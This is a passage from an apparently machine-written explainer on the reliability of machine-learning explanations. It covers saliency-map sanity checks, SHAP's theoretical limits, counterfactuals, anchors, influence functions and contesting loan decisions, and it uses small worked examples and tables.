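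Few later critics denied that an explanation should depend on the weights. They mostly disputed how to run the test and what to conclude from it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passed depended on the task. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling the weights changed the explanations from every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified.

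*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises the most serious objections to the test. Heatmaps score better the more they change, and pure noise changes completely every time, so a noisy method scores better than a clean one. Scrambling from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after the later layers are scrambled. In ResNet-34, a network whose shortcuts carry signals past individual layers, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores after a layer was scrambled, so the heatmaps should remain similar too.

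They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) predicted the effect of covering parts of an image better than plain and integrated gradients did. LRP passes the output score backwards layer by layer, dividing it among inputs in proportion to their contributions. Most of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in defending it, but the argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it.

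Researchers still use the test in 2026, mainly to rule methods out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complement to other diagnostics while acknowledging the objections. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that identifies crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. The paper compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many copies of an image with random noise added. The figures are rank correlations with the original heatmaps.

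| Layers scrambled | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier and last five feature blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its heatmap. A milder reading is that the heatmap may persist because the early layers are still intact, since the correlation drops once the scrambling extends to earlier layers. Either way, a heatmap that hardly changes when the final classifier is random is a poor guide to why the network chose one disease over another.

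Different similarity measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether scrambling a network changes its heatmap. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled a network that has a built-in heatmap. By cosine similarity, the heatmap hardly changed (0.963, where 1 means the same pattern). But the top tenth of image patches before and after scrambling overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

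*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) found a conflict similar to the one Binder and colleagues described. Heatmaps from one version of LRP on VGG-16 kept a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals after the network was completely scrambled, yet this version did best in a test that alters the highest-scoring pixels first. So a heatmap that keeps some of its structure after scrambling isn't necessarily useless.

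*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a revised test in which the analyst scrambles the whole network at once. The analyst then measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, as a fraction of its original complexity, instead of comparing the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. This should remove the advantage of noisy methods, since a heatmap that was already noise has little room to become more complex.

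### What a highlighted region leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where the network found its evidence, not what the evidence was. Suppose two networks predict from photographs how many bids a house will attract. The first has learned that buyers want cheap houses to renovate, and its only active feature map has a value at the roof equal to the wear on the tiles, from 0 to 1. The second has learned that buyers want houses in good repair, and its map has a value at the roof of 1 minus the wear. Each network's score is the sum of its map.

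For a roof with a wear of 0.5, both networks return a score of 0.5, and Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap, with a bright patch on the roof. New tiles would lower the first network's score to 0 and raise the second's to 1. A seller who sees the bright patch learns that the roof affects the score, but not whether to repair it. He will probably assume that the network scores roofs as he would, just as a doctor may assume that a network responded to the same feature she sees in the highlighted part of a scan.

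Signed pixel gradients help a little, because they show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. But a roof's condition isn't a matter of brightness, and many heatmaps omit the sign and show only absolute values. Madsen and colleagues separate the question of which part of the input mattered from the question of which ideas were responsible for the output, and hold that each needs its own kind of attribution.

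*Playing the Network Backward* gives some experimental support for distinguishing a heatmap from the calculation behind it. For each image, it separately measured how much scrambling changed the heatmap and the routes the score takes back through the network. The two measurements were almost unrelated, with rank correlations no larger than 0.19, so similar heatmaps can come from quite different calculations.

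The highlighted location can also vary with the network's architecture. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks that model people's judgments of whether images are authentic. Grad-CAM heatmaps agreed only moderately between architectures, and much less than between networks of the same architecture. Agreement ranged from strong to weak across images, so one network's heatmap is weak evidence of what another's would highlight.

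### Smoother networks

Gradients would be more useful if the network behaved almost linearly over the changes people care about. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $K$, then its prediction for the effect of a change of size $d$ is off by at most $Kd^2/2$. With $K=0.1$ and $d=1$, the error is at most 0.05, so the gradient meets the agreement condition for any tolerance above that. The saturated function has no such bound, because its slope jumps from 1 to 0 at a single point. Günther and colleagues prove a related result about when gradients are informative.

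Ordinary training doesn't keep $K$ small, but some kinds of training make gradients better behaved. In adversarial training, for example, a program slightly alters each training image in the way that most damages the network's prediction, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of such networks line up with features that people notice, such as edges, while those of ordinary networks look much noisier.

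That is evidence of plausibility, but an edge detector's output would look plausible too. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found that adversarial training also made gradients meaningful by quantitative measures. They attribute the improvement to gradients staying closer to the directions in which real images vary. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gives a similar account. It also cites earlier work in which robust networks' gradients highlighted the regions that distinguish the classes rather than distractors, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a resemblance to edges.

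The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reported. Kim and colleagues also found a trade-off between test accuracy and the interpretability of gradients. The trade-off may be mild for an analyst who only wants readable gradients and doesn't need robustness to attack. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) allowed only very small alterations to images during training. The resulting networks were not very robust, but their gradients matched human perception and their accuracy was comparable to that of standard training. Adversarial training also takes longer, because the program has to search for a damaging alteration to each image. And retraining produces a different network, so its gradients can't explain decisions that the old one has already made.

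SmoothGrad needs no retraining, but it has a related problem. It averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and this average equals the gradient of the network's average score over those copies. The heatmap therefore describes a smoothed version of the network, and an analyst has to check that this version behaves like the network in use.

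## What a local explanation can prove about a model

An applicant who receives a list of scores often wants to know something that isn't on it, such as whether the bank would accept her next year on a higher income. The list explains only one output, so she has to infer from it what the model would do with a different input. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems about when that inference is sound. The theorems assume that the scores are computed exactly, without the sampling noise in LIME and SHAP.

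### Two models small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single input, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. SHAP's formula then reduces to the output minus the average output, which is 6 here.

| Input | Output | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 10 | +4 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 |

A person whose input is 1 gets a score of +4. Raising the input to 2 lowers the output from 10 to 8, although she might conclude from the score that a higher input would help her more.

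A second model also has an average output of 6:

| Input | Output | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | +4 |

This time the person at 1 gets a score of 0, the same score the input would get if the model ignored it, even though a step in either direction changes the output by 4.

SHAP's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but its score compares her output with the average, and she wants to know what happens one step away. This doesn't only happen with strange models, since the second model is a straight line. She can work out the direction from her score only if she knows that the model is linear and which side of the average she is on.

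### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. A model with fifty features could contain either of the small models above as one of its terms, and the feature in that term would get the same misleading score. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete.

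The theorem treats reading the explanation as a statistical test. The reader sees only the scores and has to decide, for example, whether the output is constant in income near this applicant or varies noticeably. Her sensitivity is the probability that she reports variation when there is some, and her specificity is the probability that she reports none when there is none. Both probabilities have to hold for every model she hasn't ruled out. A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "it varies" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1.

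Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. Under this assumption, they prove that the sensitivity and specificity of any test that uses only the scores add up to at most 1. A reader who relies on such a test therefore can't conclude that she is doing better than random guessing.

The proof works because the scores depend on the model's outputs far from the applicant. One can fix the model's behaviour near her and adjust its outputs elsewhere until the scores take any desired values. Two models can therefore have identical scores even though one is flat in income near her and the other isn't. The reader sees the same scores for both models, so the probability $p$ of answering "it varies" is also the same. The reader is then right about the second model with probability $p$ and about the first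 with probability $1-p$, and these add up to 1. The same argument applies to telling a rising output from a falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues add that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

Scores can also mislead readers about which feature mattered. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever feature A is present. When A is absent, it returns 0 if feature B is present and 4 if B is also absent. All four combinations are equally likely. When both features are present, A alone guarantees an output of 1, and removing A would change the output to 0. But SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B −1/2. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses cases like this, where a feature that determines the prediction scores zero.

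It also shows that SHAP scores can mislead even when the model is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning there is a limit on how fast its output can change. For example, if straight lines join the points of each small model above, neither output changes by more than 10 per unit of input, but the scores at 1 are just as misleading when the baseline is still the same three inputs.

### Trained networks on eight datasets

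A theorem about every model in a class might matter little if training rarely produced the models that explanations misreport. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight datasets, repeating the training several times, and compared SHAP and integrated gradients scores with the networks' behavior. One task was to tell from the scores whether the output rose or fell as a feature increased, for example in a network that rates wine. The other was to tell whether the output depended on a feature at all near a given input, for example in a network that classifies small photographs.

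The sensitivities and specificities were close to the line for random guessing. Accuracy can look better than that when one answer is correct more often than the other. If the output rises with 80% of features, someone who always answers "it rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at any scores. The tests didn't beat guessing on accuracy either.

These experiments are stronger evidence about ordinary models than the theorem is, because nobody designed the networks to defeat SHAP. But Bilodeau and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, reported the results as curves without a summary figure for each dataset, so it is hard to tell how large an advantage over guessing they would rule out. The experiments also cover only questions about what happens near an input. They don't cover how an applicant's output compares with the average, which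 is what a SHAP score is meant to measure.

### Explanations that rule something out

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's predictions for other people, which is a weaker requirement than answering a particular question.

The reader starts with a class of models that she considers possible, such as all decision trees. When she learns her own output, she can discard the models that would have given a different one, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation may let her discard more, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other people and list every combination of predictions that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it shortens this list:

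$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

An explanation passes if it rules out even one combination, but some faithful explanations rule out none. Telling an applicant that her score is 3.5 because the model returned 3.5 is accurate but rules out nothing. The gradient of a decision tree also rules out nothing. Every tree gives the same output to everyone in a group, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

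The results depend on what the reader already knows about the model. The table includes anchors, which are rules that cover the applicant. Each anchor comes with a precision, which is the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope | Limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes |
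| SHAP with marginal averaging | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision strictly between 0 and 1 | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth, or a Lipschitz limit and the counterfactual's own score |

A model's gradient at one applicant can't prove how the model treats other people, because the model can change its slope inside a tiny region around the applicant that contains none of them. Limiting how steep the slope can be doesn't help, since the slope could still change from one allowed value to another over an arbitrarily short distance.

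SHAP's failure is less obvious because its scores depend on more than the model's outputs for people similar to the applicant. They depend on the average output and on the outputs for everyone who shares at least one exact feature value with her. If all the features are continuous, randomly drawn people share none. A deep enough tree can therefore give them any predictions and correct the average elsewhere, leaving her SHAP scores unchanged. This is true even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. If the tree might split between incomes of 41,200 and 41,300, you can't infer what one contributes from what the other does.

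A counterfactual normally establishes the model's decision for only one changed application, and the model could refuse an almost identical one. But if the counterfactual is certain to be the nearest, everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision as her, so it is informative even for the unrestricted classes in the table. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search by rules of thumb and can't guarantee that they find the nearest counterfactual. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is also informative without a depth limit, because everyone it covers gets the same decision. An analyst can't establish that precision by sampling alone, though, because the next person covered by the rule might be an exception.

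Günther and colleagues prove that, for the unrestricted classes, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. For anchors, this holds if they don't overlap. An analyst who averages the SHAP scores of ten thousand applicants still needs to assume something about the model before drawing a firm conclusion about the next applicant.

### What "uninformative" leaves open

The word "uninformative" suggests more than the theorems prove. Suppose an anchor has 99% precision. If we draw ten people at random from those it covers, there is about a 90% chance that they all get the same decision as the applicant. Most people would call that useful. The anchor still counts as uninformative because it doesn't rule out any combination of decisions for a particular ten people. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability for future research. Until someone develops it, "uninformative"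 means that an explanation proves nothing on its own, though the explanation may still be good evidence.

The models in the proofs are also stranger than most trained models, because they agree with the explanation at the applicant but do something unrelated very close by. Training might rarely produce such models, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose decision changes after a very small move from a counterfactual. The counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues don't require the model to change over such small distances, as the straight line above shows.

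These results concern tables of data, so they don't settle what an explanation of a language model can prove. The main theorem about SHAP also assumes continuous features, but loan applications contain many yes-or-no fields, for which many applicants have the same value. SHAP is informative for models that are constant within the cells of a known grid, and a table of yes-or-no fields is roughly such a grid. But if two features always have the same value and the reader already knows the average output, SHAP with marginal averaging can be uninformative even on a grid, because it queries the model about people whose values for those two features differ.

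An informative explanation may also fail to answer the reader's question. In the first small model, someone who knows that her output is 10 and her score is +4 can work out that the average is 6, so the outputs for 0 and 2 must add up to 8. This rules out many models, but she still can't tell whether raising her input would raise or lower the output. Her output would fall to 8 if the outputs for 0 and 2 are 0 and 8, and rise to 12 if they are −4 and 12. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as necessary but by no means sufficient.

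They think post-hoc explanations can still be good heuristics for debugging and exploring data, which seems right. Developers who saw "Posting" in LIME's list could check their data, so the explanation only had to suggest where to look. An applicant who has only the list is in a much weaker position, with no data to check it against.

### Adding a limit to the explanation

The positive results suggest that a bank could send, with the list, a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient shows an applicant's score falling by 0.2 for each thousand dollars of debt repaid, and the bank knows that this rate changes by at most 0.1 per thousand dollars. By the earlier bound on a gradient's error, repaying $d$ thousand dollars then lowers her score by at least $0.2d-0.05d^2$. She can be sure that repaying 1,000 dollars will lower it by between 0.15 and 0.25, and that any repayment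 below 4,000 dollars will lower it. The gradient does not guarantee either result without the limit of 0.1.

A counterfactual can also support a guarantee about nearby inputs if there is a known limit on how fast the score changes. The refused applicant's changed form, with its lower utilisation, cleared the cut-off by 0.5. If the bank knew that its score never moved by more than 0.1 per percentage point of utilisation, it could promise that any utilisation less than five points from the figure on the changed form would also pass, provided everything else on that form stayed the same.

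Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if the bank also gives a radius around the applicant and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. The bank doesn't need a limit for the whole model, but it still has to establish this local one, and the applicant has to believe it.

Limits like these are only useful if they are tight. The positive theorem for trees holds for any depth limit, however large. A reader learns a lot from a limit of 3, because a single tree of that depth sorts everyone into at most eight groups. But a forest of 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree of depth at most 3,000, and a limit that large is almost uninformative. Neural networks have a similar problem. A simple way to calculate a limit on a network's slope is to multiply together the largest amplification possible in each layer, and twenty layers that can each double a signal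 give a limit of about a million. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries, and a bank would need to know that before choosing between two limits.

One conjecture is that useful local explanations exist for all inputs only if the model is already simple. If the model is a shallow tree, it is reasonable to ask why a bank wouldn't just publish it. But "simple" here also includes smooth functions that nobody could read. For example, a network with a million weights and a tight limit on its curvature would still be a black box, but its gradients would support firm conclusions about small changes to the input.

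Ulrike von Luxburg, who worked on these theorems, proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to explanations. The promise about five points of utilisation would be one example. Her proposal appears in the abstract of a talk scheduled for 9 December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026).

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding what one wants to know and querying the model about it directly. The first small model returns 8 for an input of 2, which settles whether a higher input helps. The bank can test an applicant's income the same way.

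Showing that a feature has no effect takes more work. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an applicant's score ever moves by 0.5 or more as utilisation varies from 0% to 100%, with everything else on the form unchanged. The analyst again knows that the score changes by at most 0.1 per percentage point. If the score has moved by 0.5 at some setting, it must still differ from the original at every setting less than five points away. Twelve queries spaced nine points apart across the range must include one of those settings. If all twelve return the original score, the score never moves by 0.5 or more in that range.

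Bilodeau and colleagues analyse queries at random settings. Let $w$ be the width of the range, $L$ the limit on the rate of change, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest movement that matters. Each query then has a chance of at least $2\varepsilon/(Lw)$ of landing close enough to notice the movement, so $n$ queries have

$$\text{sensitivity}\ge 1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{Lw}\right)^n$$

Their specificity is 1, because a flat model never returns a different score. In the utilisation example, each query has a 0.1 chance of revealing the movement, so 29 queries are enough to find it with 95% probability, assuming it isn't near the end of the range. If it is right at the end, half of the settings that would reveal it fall outside the range, and she needs 59 queries.

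The limit $L$ matters only when every query returns the same score. Without it, the score could still have a narrow spike between two queries. A changed score proves that the model depends on the feature, whatever else is true of the model.

Twelve or even 59 queries is few compared with Kernel SHAP, which runs the model 100 times for every subset it samples if the background has 100 people. The number of queries rises steeply when several features can change together. With twelve settings each, three features need 1,728 queries and six need about three million. The analyst also still has to avoid combinations of feature values that no real person could have.

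Direct querying can also answer questions about a whole population. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) masks one feature throughout a test set and records, for each case, whether the model performs better with the real value or without it. If the feature doesn't help, the real value should improve performance in no more than about half the cases. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, the chance of at least 60 improvements in 100 independent cases would be about 3%. This tests whether the feature makes the model more accurate across the test set, so it can't show whether the feature affected one applicant's refusal.

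The main drawback of direct querying is that the analyst has to think of the question first. An attribution list can help with that. An analyst who sees utilisation near the top can vary it and check whether the model's score changes, using the list to form hypotheses and the model to test them. A low attribution is a poor reason to skip a feature, because in the straight-line model an input that entirely determined the output had an attribution of zero. An applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so she depends on the bank or an auditor with access to query it for her.

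## Counterfactuals, rules and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected loan applicant a changed application that the bank has run through the model and found it would approve. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as something people could act on without understanding the model. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells her it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

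### Finding the nearest approved application

The program keeps the model $f$ fixed and looks for an input $x'$ that gets close to a target output $y'$ while staying close to the original $x$:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

It solves this repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is near enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

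where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median value of feature $k$. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. Adding absolute differences instead of squares favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

In this example, the refused applicant scores 3.5 above the cut-off, uses 90% of her credit and has a two-year credit history. The model adds a joint penalty of 4 when utilisation is above 50% and the history is under four years. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is 20 percentage points for utilisation and one year for history.

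| Change | Distance | Fall in score | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 90% to 50% | 40/20 = 2 | 4 | Repay debt |
| History from two years to four | 2/1 = 2 | 4 | Wait two years |

Both changes get her the loan and both are equally near, so a program that returns one answer picks between them arbitrarily. If the bank measured the spread among customers whose histories vary more, with a MAD of two years, the longer history would be at a distance of only 1, and the program would return that change and leave out repaying debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, and a bank should probably do at least that.

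Search programs can miss the nearest counterfactual by stopping at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from random points and keep the best result, but this doesn't always work. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared Wachter's method with seven others on the same people. On diabetes data, the average distance per feature was 0.447 for Wachter's method and 0.276 for a method called APΔS, even though APΔS had to meet an extra condition. Wachter's search must therefore have missed nearer counterfactuals for at least some people.

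### When correct advice fails

One run of the model is enough to check whether a counterfactual is faithful. The check is worth doing because some programs search for counterfactuals using a stand-in for the model. One method in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison uses LIME's linear fit, and on a wine-quality dataset only 73% of its suggestions produced the intended prediction from the real network.

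Checking that the advice is useful is much harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger. A program can easily rule out changes to age, but accounting for causal links between features is more difficult. Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignore these links because accurate causal models are hard to build. Suppose the loan applicant lowers her utilisation by paying off her cards with a loan from another lender, whose credit check adds an inquiry to her file. Her changed form cleared the cut-off by 0.5. If her three existing inquiries account for 2.5 points, a fourth adds about 0.8, and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was still true, because it described a form on which nothing else had changed.

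The bank may also have retrained its model by the time she reapplies. Kostrzewa and Zięba altered small neural networks in eight ways, such as retraining on resampled data or changing the architecture. On average, none of the eight changed more than 5% of the networks' predictions. Counterfactuals were far more fragile, because the search stops just past the decision boundary and a small shift in the boundary is enough to undo them. These are the averages for HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit:

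| Method | Counterfactuals that still pass | Distance per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved case in the data | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS, which tests small random changes to the network's weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE, which tests a set of retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, which moves towards a case where the output is stable | 100% | 0.96 |

On breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from APΔS, which looks like the best choice here, survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. A robustness figure is therefore of little use unless you know what kind of update the bank will make. The methods that held up across all eight kinds of update usually required people to make bigger changes. The figures are also based on the assumption that people make exactly the recommended changes, however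 long that takes.

Following the advice can even cause a model update that makes the advice useless. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company whose model favours programmers with a lot of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, some will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it. In a test based on college admissions data, acceptance among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining, but it didn't fall when the advice was limited to actions that made people better qualified. König and colleagues set up the test so that the superficial change was easier, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

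Advice to become better qualified can fail too. In one of their constructed examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It advises the people it rejects to get a degree, but they all score low on an unrecorded trait, and only 18% of them are qualified even with a degree. When these new degree holders make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share of all degree holders drops to about 43%, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. A lender could protect applicants from these failures by honouring its advice for a fixed period, though it would sometimes have to lend to people its new model would refuse.

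### Anchors

A counterfactual shows what would change a decision. An anchor is a rule that is almost always enough to keep the decision the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the method partly because a list of LIME scores gives no indication of how far it applies. Besides its precision, an anchor has a coverage, which is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants:

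| Rule | Covered | Refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation above 50% | 400 | 300 | 75% | 40% |
| Same, and history under four years | 150 | 147 | 98% | 15% |
| Same, and at least three inquiries | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4% |

*MAnchors* (2025) defines the aim as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold. With a threshold of 95%, that is the two-condition rule. The program can't compute precision exactly, so it samples inputs that satisfy each candidate rule until it can pick a good one with high probability. Coverage can also take a lot of computation. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software for text looks for the shortest rule instead, since shorter rules tend to cover more.

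The two-condition rule preserves the joint effect, which the feature attribution split into 2 and 2. A friend with 60% utilisation and a three-year history can also use the rule to see what to expect. In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people given linear explanations.

But an applicant who lowers her utilisation to 45% only leaves the group that the rule covers. She may still be refused for another reason, so an anchor is a poor source of advice. Its precision also depends on how the program samples inputs, and as with LIME, the samples can include people who could not exist. With complicated models, an anchor may also cover almost nobody else, in which case it does little more than describe the applicant. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*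 (2024) found that anchors had relatively high coverage on decision trees and random forests, but not on LightGBM, which builds many trees that correct one another.

### Similar cases and influential cases

Some explanations consist of past cases. A program can retrieve the training cases most similar to the new case, or it can estimate which training cases affected the model's output, and the two methods may pick completely different cases. Suppose a model predicts the cost of repairing a building as a fixed rate times its size, and learns the rate by least squares from two buildings, one with size 1 and cost 1 and the other with size 10 and cost 20. For a new building of size 1, the model predicts a cost of about 1.99. The small training building is the most similar, but the large one affected the prediction far more, because training without it would lower the prediction to 1, while training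 without the small one would raise it only to 2.

| Training data | Predicted cost of the new building |
|---|---|
| Both buildings | 1.99 |
| Without the building of size 1 | 2.00 |
| Without the building of size 10 | 1.00 |

Retrieval returns the building of size 1, which hardly affects the prediction. The large building almost entirely determines it.

Retrieved cases can show what happened to similar people, which helps a loan officer notice a prediction that is unusual for similar applicants, but they aren't evidence that the model relied on those cases unless it computes its output from stored cases, as prototype networks do. Which cases are retrieved depends on the distance measure, as it does for counterfactuals. Using the nearest approved applicant as a counterfactual guarantees that it describes a possible person, but showing that applicant's file to a stranger raises a privacy problem.

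To measure influence exactly, an analyst would retrain the model without each case in turn. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model trained on $n$ cases, removing case $z$ changes the output for $x$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the error on $z$ with respect to the model's weights, $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change, and $\nabla f(x)$ converts the shift in the weights into a change in the output.

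For the small building, the formula gives a rise of 0.0098, and the true rise is 0.0099. For the large one, it gives a fall of 0.0098, but the true fall is 0.99, about a hundred times as much. The formula assumes that removing one case barely changes the model, which is badly wrong when that case dominates the training data. Two buildings are an extreme example, but real datasets also contain unusual cases with a lot of leverage. In large neural networks, $H$ is too big to compute exactly, which adds another source of error.

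An influence score estimates how training on a particular case affected the model's output. An analyst can test this estimate by removing the case and retraining, preferably several times because random variation in training also changes the output. The score can help a developer find a mislabelled case, but it doesn't identify which features of that case mattered.

### Contesting a decision

An applicant may think the refusal is wrong and want the bank to reverse it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors don't give her sufficient grounds for a reversal. They trained a decision tree on German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused for a credit amount of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, one of the tree's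 decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

In a simplified version of a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues, a feature $x$ equals the true probability of repayment, the bank approves anyone whose predicted probability is above 0.5, and its model wrongly doubles every $x$ below 0.5. An applicant with an $x$ of 0.20 gets a prediction of 0.40 and is refused, while one with an $x$ of 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The model wrongly approves the second applicant, but its refusal of the first is correct, even though the two are close together. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition establishes, at most, that the model makes an error somewhere nearby.

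They propose three kinds of evidence that would be more effective. The applicant could show that the bank used a wrong value and that the correct one reverses the decision, or she could present relevant facts that the model never considered. She could also point to disagreement within a Rashomon set, a group of equally well-supported models from the same development process. If 30 of 100 such models approve her and 70 refuse, either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This last kind seems weaker than the others, because disagreement alone cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of error.

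Huang and Grote offer the best reply, although they aren't responding to this paper. They ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual can meet that lower standard, most clearly in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades, and its counterfactuals for two black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that race affected their predicted grades. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, so a bank could avoid scrutiny by sending only counterfactuals of that kind.

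Huang and Grote would therefore let people test their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker. But the number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of protected attributes. Even if each attribute has only one alternative value, checking every combination takes three queries for two attributes and 1,023 for ten. Unlimited queries could also let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that people need a forum, clear standards and effective remedies as well as information.

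Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to query the model, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a single suspicious result. The jump between 1,344 and 1,382 seems enough reason for a person to look at the file again. But if most models have errors near most applicants, that standard would send nearly every refusal to review. A better complaint in the German example is about the model as a whole. The tree was right about 68% of applicants, but 70% of the people in the data were good risks, so the bank would have been right slightly more often by approving everyone.

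## Models simple enough to read

A bank could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read in full. Applicants could then work out for themselves which changes would have reversed the decision, and an auditor could check any case by hand.

### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

A scorecard adds up points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line example that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years.

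| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

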